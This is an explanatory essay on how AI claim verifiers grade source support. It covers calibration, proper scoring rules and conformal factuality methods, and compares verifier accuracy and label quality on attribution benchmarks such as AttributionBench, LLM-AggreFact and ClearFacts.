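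An example from QuantEcon carries over to verifiers. Suppose a verifier grades unsupported claims low, middle and high 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and supported claims 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Tossing a coin for each middle grade turns this into a binary verdict that is right 75% of the time for both kinds of claim. With the costs above and 80% of claims supported, the best policy costs 66 per 100 claims with the three grades and 85 with the coin-toss verdict. Most of that difference comes from the coin, since a binary verdict that counts every middle grade as "not supported" costs 70. If half of the claims are supported, the three grades and the coin-toss verdict both cost 75. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that extra detail cannot lower the best achievable payoff, but the gain may be zero.

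The guarantee holds only if the recipient knows how often the source supports claims with each grade and acts on this correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example of a person who doesn't meet these conditions. In terms of claims, suppose that half are supported, that keeping a supported one gains 20, and that keeping an unsupported one loses 30. Deleting a claim gains nothing, so keeping it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.6. A binary verdict sorts the claims into a third with a *p* of 0 and two thirds with a *p* of 0.75. A finer verdict splits the upper group into equal halves with 0.625 and 0.875. A user who takes these numbers at face value keeps the whole upper group either way and gains 5 per claim on average.

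Suppose a user only half trusts the verifier and moves every probability halfway back towards 0.5. The binary verdict's 0.75 becomes 0.625, so the user still keeps the upper group and gains 5. With the finer verdict, 0.625 becomes 0.5625, so the user deletes those claims and the average gain drops to about 4.6. A user who overreacts to verdicts can even end up worse off than with no verdict. Whitmeyer considers people who systematically distort the correct probabilities, and proves that correct (Bayesian) updating is the only rule in this class under which finer information never hurts and can always help in some decision. A language model that revises its own text also uses verdicts, and it may well misinterpret a "0.7" or a "partial".

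The other condition is that the coarser verdict must be obtainable from the finer one. Two separate verifiers often don't meet it. In the earlier table of invented counts, neither the lenient nor the strict verifier's verdicts can be converted into the other's, even with coin tosses, so neither verifier is better for every user. A model trained to give three support levels is also a different model from one trained to answer yes or no. If it is worse at telling full support from everything else, users gain detail but lose accuracy on that distinction, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle whether the detail is worth the loss.

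### Calibration and the Brier score

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 work only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that the source supports 70% of the claims with a reported *p* of 0.7, for example. If a verifier reports 0.95 for a group of claims of which only 80% are supported, the program keeps them at an expected loss of 2 per claim, when revising them would have meant a loss of 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities also affect a related policy, Chow's rule, which is a common way to trade off wrong decisions against cases that a classifier declines to decide. With such errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off.

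Calibration alone doesn't make a verifier useful. If 80% of all claims are supported, a verifier that reports 0.8 every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. A good measure should reward both calibration and probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the evidence justifies them.

The Brier score does both. It comes from weather forecasting, where people could sometimes get a better score by announcing something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that removes this incentive. For one claim, the score is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability of support and *y* is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

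To see why it rewards honesty, suppose that a verifier's real probability for a claim is *q* and it reports *r*. With probability *q* the penalty is (1 − *r*)², and otherwise it is *r*². The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*qr* + *q* = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on the report, and (*r* − *q*)² is smallest when *r* equals *q*. A verifier whose real probability is 0.7 therefore has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1. The square is essential because if the penalty were just the distance between *r* and *y*, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, which would reward exaggeration. Plain accuracy doesn't reward reporting 0.7 either, since every report above the threshold gets the same score.

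Brier illustrates the score with ten forecasts, in a period when it rained three times. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well and scored 0.19. (Both numbers are twice what the formula above would give, because Brier adds up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain".)

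A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest report gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is, like the Brier score, strictly proper. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose a verifier gives an unsupported claim a 0.99 probability of being supported. Its Brier penalty is 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 it would get for a probability of 0.9, but its logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The logarithmic score therefore seems the better choice where a confident wrong acceptance is especially harmful.

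### Adding up binary verdicts

A developer can also measure the degree of support without a graded verifier, by counting how many of a sentence's atomic claims pass a binary check. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) similarly defines partial correctness as the fraction of an answer's sub-claims that follow from the reference text.

Errors compound when every verdict has to be right, as with the false alarms on split sentences. Five independent checks at 95% accuracy are all right only about 77% of the time. *MiniCheck* cites biographies with 26 to 41 facts, and at the same accuracy the chance of getting every verdict right is about 26% for 26 facts and 12% for 41. To get all five right 95% of the time, each check would have to be about 99% accurate. Checks are rarely independent, because one misread passage can make several verdicts wrong. A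 completely correct set is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests, but errors also come in clusters.

The count of supported parts is less sensitive to errors. About 98% of the time, at most one of five independent checks gives a wrong verdict, so the degree of support is seldom off by more than a fifth. A degree of "about four fifths" is therefore more reliable than the statement that every part is supported. However, a single wrong verdict can still lead a reader to correct the wrong part.

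Counting verdicts also discards the verifier's confidence in each one. If a verifier gives each of five claims a 0.8 probability of being supported, all five pass a threshold of 0.5 and the count is five, although on average one of them is unsupported. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the correct expected count of four.

### Scores and guaranteed error rates

Some developers want to guarantee that, say, 90% of answers contain no unsupported claim. Mohri and Hashimoto achieve this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into guarantees. Their method splits an answer into sub-claims, scores each one, deletes those that score below a threshold, and merges the rest into a new answer. They set the threshold using a calibration set of answers whose sub-claims people have labelled.

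Take nine calibration answers and a target of 80%.

1. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim. If an answer has a supported claim at 0.9, an unsupported one at 0.7 and a supported one at 0.6, its threshold lies just above 0.7. The supported claim at 0.6 is lost too.
2. Sort the nine thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Use the eighth for all new answers.

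If a new answer comes from the same population as the nine, the threshold it requires is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions in the ranking. With probability 8/10 it is no higher than the eighth threshold, in which case the method removes every unsupported claim. In general, with *n* calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, the method uses the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

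The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be calibrated probabilities, and it would hold even if they were random, but a poor score makes the method delete more claims. If the score is a binary verdict, the method can return only the whole answer, the claims that passed, or nothing. If the claims that passed are free of errors in 85% of answers, the method can guarantee 90% only by returning nothing. A finer score lets the developer delete a few more claims instead.

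Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4. Their best practical score was the number of times a sub-claim recurred when GPT-4 answered the same question five more times. For biographies, removing about half of the sub-claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly a quarter to about 80%. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the sub-claims raised that share by about 15 points. However, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as answers. With the small sets in this test, the achieved rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points across sets.

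Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method by giving a source to both the model that writes the answer and the model that scores it. They had several language models score claims either from 0 to 1 or as true or false, and the numeric scores reliably gave better results. Averaging five responses also helped, and is another way to get a graded score, since five true-or-false answers average to one of six values. Small entailment models matched or beat the language models as scorers, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

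Chen and colleagues also found that at strict targets the method often returned an empty answer, which counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The guarantee also failed when the calibration answers came from a different language model, or when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding such false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the calibration set matches later use, and a developer can't assume a close match after changing the model or the kind of question.

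Two later papers extend the method to harder settings, and both need a score for each claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) applies it to chains of reasoning, where deleting one step can leave a later step unsupported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to answers that draw on several rounds of search, and measures how much of each answer remains as the target rises.

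### The case for two verdicts

The best theoretical argument for binary verdicts is that people should be able to label them more consistently. Labellers only have to decide whether the source supports everything in the claim. A three-level scale also makes them separate partly supported claims from unsupported ones, which is hard because almost any false sentence about a study contains something the source supports, if only that the study took place. The middle level also groups claims with very different problems. An unsupported "significantly" and an unsupported main finding both make a claim partly supported, but the first needs a small edit and the second may need a new sentence. Labellers may also choose "partial" because they are unsure, so the label can reflect their doubt as well as the degree of support. These are good reasons to expect labellers to disagree about the middle level,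 but how often they do is an empirical question.

A binary standard is also harder to weaken. A developer who reports that 95% of claims have "at least partial support" may be describing a system that puts an unsupported qualifier in half its sentences. Under a binary standard, all of those sentences count as failures.

These are good arguments against graded labels, but not against graded outputs. The Brier score needs only a 0 or a 1 for each claim, so binary labels are enough to test or train a verifier's confidence. Conformal methods need only binary labels too. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled sub-claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, then merged these into two groups before calibrating. Binary labels on atomic claims can also be combined into a degree of support. A developer can therefore keep one strict standard for labelling and still give an agent a probability for each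 part of a sentence. Three-level labels are most useful for sentences that don't split cleanly into atomic claims, where the choice between repairing and deleting depends on how much of the sentence is worth saving.

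## How accurate verifiers are on attribution benchmarks

A probability or support level is of little use if the verifier can't tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Researchers measure that ability with attribution benchmarks, which are sets of claims and sources labelled by people. The best verifiers score between about 75% and 90%, depending on the benchmark and the measure. But many of the labels are wrong or debatable, and verifiers with the same score can make opposite errors.

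### Two large pooled benchmarks

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) pools seven datasets of claims with cited evidence, including ExpertQA and the search-engine claims that Liu and colleagues labelled. Some datasets had two labels and some had three, so the benchmark reduces them all to "attributable" and "not attributable". Only full support counts as attributable, so a partly supported claim gets the same label as a fabricated one. Each dataset has equal numbers of both labels, and the measure is macro F1. Four datasets supply 13,322 training examples and 1,610 test claims. The other three supply only test claims, 1,686 in total, to test verifiers on unfamiliar material.

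The scores below date from early 2024.

| Model | Four datasets with training data | Three unfamiliar datasets | ExpertQA (one of the four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned, reasons first | 73.3 | 78.9 | 59.2 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B), not fine-tuned | 73.6 | 81.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 81.9 | 61.1 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), fine-tuned | 78.5 | 81.1 | 61.8 |
| AttrScore-Flan-T5 (3B), fine-tuned | 77.7 | 84.2 | 56.8 |

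ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in 32 fields, was by far the hardest dataset. No model scored above 61.8 on it, and guessing would score about 50. Larger models weren't reliably better. The best result on the unfamiliar datasets came from a model with 3 billion parameters that had already been trained on entailment and fact-checking before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it.

Much of the gain from fine-tuning seems to come from learning which claims the benchmark counts as supported. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 62.0 on the search-engine claims, passing about 61% of the unsupported claims and rejecting only 8% of the supported ones. Afterwards it scored 82.0, passing 13% of the unsupported claims and rejecting 23% of the supported ones. The dataset counts partly supported claims as unsupported, which GPT-3.5 could not have inferred before fine-tuning because the prompt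 asked only whether the reference supports the claim.

Longer instructions improved accuracy much less than training did. Li and colleagues first told GPT-3.5 to break the claim into components, then added an instruction to check every detail strictly, and then another to allow reasonable inferences. Overall accuracy barely changed, because each new instruction mostly reduced either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections while increasing the other. Adding the user's question to the prompt didn't help either, and the model sometimes rejected a supported claim because the claim didn't answer the question.

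The other large pool is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced with ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. Adding RAGTruth later brought it to eleven datasets and 29,300 test claims. It also counts partial support as no support, but its labels aren't balanced. In the original ten datasets, the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% in one set of news summaries to 77% in Reveal, a set of reasoning steps written by language models. Verifiers are therefore scored by balanced accuracy, which is calculated for each dataset and then averaged. Because every dataset has equal weight in that average, RAGTruth accounts for only one eleventh of the final score even though it supplies more than half of the test claims.

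In 2024, GPT-4 led on the ten datasets with 75.3%, followed by the small Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck with 74.7%. Later that year, MiniCheck's 7B version ranked first on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ahead of much larger models. Rao and colleagues report 77.4% for it and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2026, their ThinknCheck reached 78.1%, and a version with extra scientific and arithmetic training reached 79.2%. ThinknCheck's scores aren't directly comparable with the others because it was trained on the benchmark's development set, which may have taught it how each dataset tends to be labelled.

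The best score thus rose by only four points in two years, although language models improved greatly in that time. Even GPT-6 Astra averaged just 73.8% in do Rosario and Atef's test, which was too small to be precise. Recent general models look better on single datasets, but their ranking differs between datasets. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum*, a listing of published results from January 2026, gives macro F1 scores of 85.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80.2 for GPT-5 and 74.3 for MiniCheck on claims about broadcast interviews. In Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, which covers council meetings, GPT-5 leads with 87.6, compared with 84.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77.8 for MiniCheck.

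Wrong labels would help explain why scores on LLM-AggreFact rise so slowly. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and a verifier is right 90% of the time whether or not the label is correct. The verifier agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, while a perfect verifier would score 90%.

### Errors by verifiers and errors in labels

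Li and colleagues examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made when it reasoned before answering. They attributed 66% of the errors to a failure to compare details. In one case, GPT-3.5 treated the claim that a man "became a traitor" as equivalent to evidence that he seemed to have been a Party leader who fell out of favor with the regime.

Failures of this type caused both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. GPT-3.5 overlooked a detail of the claim in 43% of its wrong acceptances and drew an unjustified inference in 41%. In 46% of its wrong rejections it misread or overlooked a detail of the evidence, and in 39% it missed an inference that people find easy. Stricter prompts may have helped so little because discouraging inference prevents some wrong acceptances but also causes wrong rejections.

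Li and colleagues attributed another 26.8% of the errors to a difference in what the annotators and the model had read. The annotators had often seen the whole web page and the rest of the answer, while the model received one claim and a short extract. The 26.8% includes the 11.2% of errors where Li and colleagues doubted the label itself. Their example is the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract says that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Li and colleagues thought that nobody could reach the label "attributable" from this extract. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the label looks right and the model failed to subtract. Li and colleagues seem to have misjudged the label even though they were looking for bad ones.

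### ClearFacts

Seo and colleagues measured how much bad labels affect comparisons of verifiers. They started with the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, Hover (claims that require facts from several Wikipedia pages) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex sources). They used a language model to discard about 42% of the claims because they were unclear or impossible to check on their own, and a program to remove a further 3% that copied the source almost word for word. The final sample had 1,749 examples, split evenly between the two labels.

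Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers looked for suspicious ones.

1. Four general models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and gave reasons. In 40% of the examples, at least one of them disagreed with the label.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the reasoning behind these disagreements. It checked whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, whether it matched the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 examples passed all three checks.
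3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

They found that 117 labels were wrong and 159 cases were ambiguous. In the other 68, the model had made a mistake, most often by missing a detail of the claim or misreading the evidence, as in the AttributionBench errors. The work was hard for people too. Each example took about four minutes, and the two readers initially agreed in only 52.4% of cases, so the researchers rechecked many of their answers. They then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases to create ClearFacts, which has 1,590 examples. The ambiguous cases form a separate set called GrayFacts.

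Most of the bad labels were on claims marked unsupported. The number of claims with that label fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly, so at least a fifth of the original "unsupported" labels must have been wrong or debatable. In the summaries of CNN articles, the number of unsupported labels fell from 47 to 21. Verifiers that had accepted the claims with bad labels had lost points for verdicts that were correct or at least defensible.

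The table gives macro F1 for six of the nine verifiers that Seo and colleagues ranked. The general models had no worked examples in their prompts.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |
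| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

Cleaning moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth. Its original lead of 0.7 points over o1 could easily be due to chance, because each score in a test of this size has a standard error of about one point. On ClearFacts, o1 leads MiniCheck by 4.2 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

With nine worked examples in the prompt, o1 had the highest score on ClearFacts at 88.7, compared with 83.8 for ClearCheck and 81.2 for MiniCheck. MiniCheck's score varied widely by type of claim. On the claims from LLM-AggreFact it scored 86.7, not far below the 90.9 of o1 with worked examples, but on CoverBench it scored 60.0 and o1 scored 78.5. A small specialised verifier is therefore a reasonable choice for checking summaries and short answers, but not for claims that require calculation or several steps of inference.

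The cleaning procedure probably favored general models somewhat. It could find a wrong label only where at least one of four general models disagreed with it, so wrong labels that all four accepted remain, including any that only a specialised verifier would have caught. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 and the other general models they ranked had the same prompt and are likely to share many of the four's judgments. The corrections are sound as far as the two readers could tell, but part of MiniCheck's fall may be due to the one-sided search for errors.

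Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their figure of 16% bad examples to the original datasets, because they had filtered and resampled the claims first. In a separate trial on 100 random claims from each dataset, the filter kept only 15 from RAGTruth and 36 from ExpertQA. The claims in ClearFacts are therefore clearer than those a verifier ordinarily receives, so verifiers probably score higher on it than they would in practice.

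In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues let auditors revise the benchmark's labels before scoring any verifier, and they publish the benchmark in numbered versions. The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three additional rounds of auditing. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at auditing existing labels than at labeling from scratch. If verifiers prompt the revisions, though, this method has the same weakness as ClearFacts, because nobody reexamines a wrong label that the verifiers accept.

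### Very low scores on GrayFacts

On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, which seems to suggest that strong models handle ambiguity badly. Seo and colleagues suspect that the original datasets treat borderline claims differently. But inconsistent labels alone would not explain o1's score, because a verifier should agree with such labels about half the time and score near 50, while a score of 9.4 requires contradicting almost every label.

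The way the examples were chosen explains this better. GrayFacts includes an example only if at least one of four capable models contradicted its label, with reasoning that passed three checks. The scoring still treats that label as correct, so any model that usually agrees with those four will be marked wrong on most of these examples.

The published figures support this explanation. Averaged over the whole set, o1 judged about 86% of the claims to be supported. It could do that and have a macro F1 of 9.4 only if at least three quarters of the original labels were "not supported". So its low score shows that it tends to accept borderline claims that the annotators had rejected. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each accepted about 56% of the claims, which is the main reason they scored higher.

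The GrayFacts results that don't depend on the disputed labels are more informative. The verdicts of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, which is good evidence that the GrayFacts claims are harder to judge. Adding the nine worked examples to the prompt lowered the share of GrayFacts claims that o1 accepted from about 86% to 60%. A developer can therefore change how strictly a model treats borderline claims by choosing the examples in its prompt, but first has to decide how strict the model should be.

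### Equal scores with different errors

Verifiers with almost the same balanced accuracy often flag different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact, counting RAGTruth's four parts separately for a total of fourteen datasets. The two best, MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 77.4% and 76.2% balanced accuracy. On five of the datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either verifier flagged were flagged by both. On ExpertQA the two had equal balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

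Such differences matter when a developer uses a verifier to estimate how often a system makes unsupported claims. In summaries of broadcast interviews, all five verifiers had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. But GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 12.9 points, while both of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it. The errors grew when Godbole and Jia scored whole summaries, which count as supported only if every sentence is supported. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported summaries by up to 29.8 points.

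The verifiers compared systems more reliably than they estimated each system's error rate. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and MiniCheck 7B misjudged 20%, but all the mistakes were about whether a difference was statistically significant. No verifier rated one system significantly better than another when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. A verifier can therefore be good enough to choose between two systems even if it estimates their error rates poorly.

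All five verifiers also relied heavily on shared wording. Godbole and Jia grouped the claims by the share of their adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also wrongly rejected more supported claims when the overlap was low. A verifier could therefore miss the one unsupported word, "significantly", in the running example about 60% of participants, because most of the words around it come from the source or closely paraphrase it.

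Godbole and Jia then tried to correct the estimated error rates with a few labelled claims. They used MiniCheck 7B on RAGTruth, took labelled claims from one of six text-generating systems, and tested the correction on the other five. One method needs only binary verdicts. Suppose that a verifier flags a share *a* of unsupported claims and a share *b* of supported ones. If the true share of unsupported claims is *e*, the verifier will flag a share *q* = *ae* + *b*(1 − *e*) of all claims. Solving for *e* gives

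*e* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3, the estimate is 0.2. But if the labelled sample contains few unsupported claims, the value of *a* may be very inaccurate. If the developer uses *a* = 0.5 instead, the estimate rises to 0.33.

The other methods need the verifier score. Godbole and Jia chose the threshold that either made the estimated error rate match the labelled one or maximized balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error of the resulting estimates, in percentage points, for the four parts of RAGTruth.

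| Correction | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Answers to search questions | Recent news summaries | Descriptions of businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| Formula, from binary verdicts | 15.3 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 26.9 |
| Threshold that matches the error rate | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Threshold with the best balanced accuracy | 14.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 19.3 |

Matching the error rate helped in all four parts, while the formula made three worse. This is an advantage of a verifier that outputs its score and not just a verdict. Balanced accuracy is the wrong target for this purpose, because a threshold that maximises it can leave many more errors in one direction than in the other. However, matching the error rate only corrects an average and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

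The choice of threshold also affects benchmark results. *MiniCheck* reports that choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised the trained version of SummaC from 62.1% to 71.3%, but raised the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck by only 0.4 points. SummaC's scores therefore separated supported from unsupported claims much better than its result at the default threshold suggested.

### Judges of citations in a research report

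*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, a long report on 25 subjects, from sourdough baking to quantum computing. Leung and colleagues inserted errors into about 60% of the report's claims, using 19 kinds of edit. One edited claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. The report contains 624 pairs of claims and citations, each labeled separately for whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim.

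Six language models proposed the labels. A human reviewer checked all of them and decided the 378 on which the models disagreed, including 115 about factual support. 18.4% of the pairs were labeled as factually supported, so more than half of the unedited claims seem to have lacked support too.

Leung and colleagues tested eight language models as judges. For factual support, F1 for the label "supported" ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence intervals of all eight overlapped, but overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, so the researchers' conclusion that the judges are statistically indistinguishable is too strong. Because all eight models judged the same pairs, a test that compares them pair by pair could detect smaller differences.

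The judges also made clearly different errors, as the next table shows for two with similar F1. The wrong rejections come from the published rates of 18.3% and 47.0%, and the wrong acceptances are calculated from those rates and F1. The last row uses the penalties from the earlier example, 10 for keeping an unsupported claim and 2 for deleting a supported one.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
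| F1 for "supported" | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims rejected (of 115) | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) | 71 | 12 |
| Total cost | 752 | 228 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the higher F1, but its total error penalty is more than three times as high. It is the better choice only if rejecting a supported claim is at least 1.8 times as bad as accepting an unsupported one. That might be true of a system that sends rejected claims to an expensive human reviewer, but not of one meant to prevent false citations from being published.

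Leung and colleagues report that the judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the kind of edit. Claims that mix true and false elements were among the hardest to catch. They conclude that the judges mainly fail by rejecting good citations, but GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed more claims than were labeled as supported, so they wrongly accepted more claims than they wrongly rejected.

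A judge's price was a poor guide to its quality, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. All the results come from a single report full of deliberate errors, so the ranking could differ for ordinary reports. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to make the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall F1 for factual support, but on the disputed cases, which the human reviewer decided, its F1 fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780. Such a drop would be expected if Claude Opus 4.6 had benefited from helping to make the labels, although the disputed cases may also differ in other ways.

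### What binary labels leave out

These benchmarks merge partial support and no support into one label, so none of them can test whether a verifier distinguishes the two. For example, a benchmark might contain 100 claims, of which the source fully supports 50, partly supports 30 and doesn't support 20. A verifier that assigns all three levels correctly would score 100%, but so would one that identifies full support correctly and assigns "partial" and "none" at random to the rest. Only the first verifier could show an agent which claims are worth repairing.

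The benchmarks also differ in how they score partly supported claims. AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact count them as unsupported. Leung and colleagues asked their models for a 0 or a 1, but in 29% of the disputed decisions at least one model used for labeling gave 0.5, which their scoring rule treats as a pass. A verifier that learned one of these rules would lose points for applying it on a benchmark that uses the other.

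Binary labels are enough to compute a Brier score, but the main results on these benchmarks score only final verdicts, not probabilities. Balanced samples would also distort a test of confidence. Suppose a verifier is calibrated for a system whose claims are supported 80% of the time, and it gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being supported, or odds of 9 to 1. In a sample where half the claims are supported, the prior odds are 1 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so the correct odds for that claim are a quarter as high, at 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69. The verifier would look overconfident on AttributionBench or ClearFacts even though its probabilities were right for the system it was built to check.

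Attribution benchmarks score a verifier's verdict but not its structured diagnosis of what is wrong with the claim. For example, a source might not support the word "significantly" in the claim "60% of participants significantly improved". A verifier that rejects the claim for that reason earns the same point as one that rejects it for a bad reason, such as the source using "subjects" instead of "participants".

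Removing ambiguous claims makes binary scores more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases in which a graded verdict might help most. For a claim that half of all careful readers would accept, the best output is arguably a probability near 0.5. To test this, researchers would need many readers to judge each claim, then compare the verifier's probability with the share who accept it. GrayFacts scores verifiers against a single original label for each claim, so a verifier that reported 0.5 throughout would get no credit for identifying the claims as ambiguous.

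## Whether people and models can grade support consistently

A three-level scale is useful only if different judges mean the same thing by "partial". The largest test of this comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, which in 2024 included a track for systems that search for passages and write an answer citing them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 submissions to questions on 36 topics. Each judge read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o's prompt suggested applying the AIS test.

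### Disagreement about partial support

On 22 of the topics, the human judges graded support without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They chose the same level of support as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. The table gives each combination of labels as a percentage of all pairs. Some cells were calculated from the published totals and may be off by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Human judge | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | All |
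|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| All | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

Two judges who labelled at random in these proportions would agree on 34% of the pairs (0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180). Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, which is low for labels meant to decide what happens to a claim.

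The human judges and GPT-4o could tell full support from none fairly well, but they disagreed about partial support almost as often as chance would predict. One label was "full" and the other "none" in only 7% of pairs, compared with 23% expected from random labelling. Disagreements involving "partial" occurred in 37% of pairs, compared with an expected 43%.

GPT-4o's "partial" label was an especially poor guide to the human judge's label. When GPT-4o chose "partial", the human judge chose "full" in 25% of cases, "partial" in 33% and "none" in 42%. Across all pairs, the human judge's shares were 41%, 25% and 35%. GPT-4o also graded more generously than the human judge, choosing a higher level of support in 31% of pairs and a lower one in 13%.

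The same counts show how agreement changes when the labels are merged:

| Scale | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 56% | 34% | 0.33 |
| Three levels, half credit for a neighbouring level | 74% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Full against everything else | 74% | 51% | 0.47 |
| Any support against none | 75% | 60% | 0.37 |

The strict binary rule, which accepts only full support, gives the most consistent labels, as expected from the theoretical case for two verdicts. But much of the three-level scale's disadvantage disappears when labels one level apart count as a smaller disagreement than labels two levels apart. The lenient binary rule, which accepts any support, is little more consistent than the three-level scale, so having two labels doesn't guarantee consistency. The binary figures come from merging three-level labels afterwards, and people given only two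 labels might have judged differently.

### Showing judges the model's label

On the other 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72% of 4,165 pairs, and kappa rose to about 0.57.

All of this gain came from partial support. Disagreements involving "partial" fell from 37% of pairs to 20%, while those between "full" and "none" stayed between 7% and 8%. The judges agreed with 59% of GPT-4o's "partial" labels, compared with 33% when they worked from scratch. They seem to have overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was clearly wrong and accepted its label when they were unsure, though this isn't certain because the topics were different. Either way, a dataset labelled like this would overstate how well GPT-4o matches independent human judgment.

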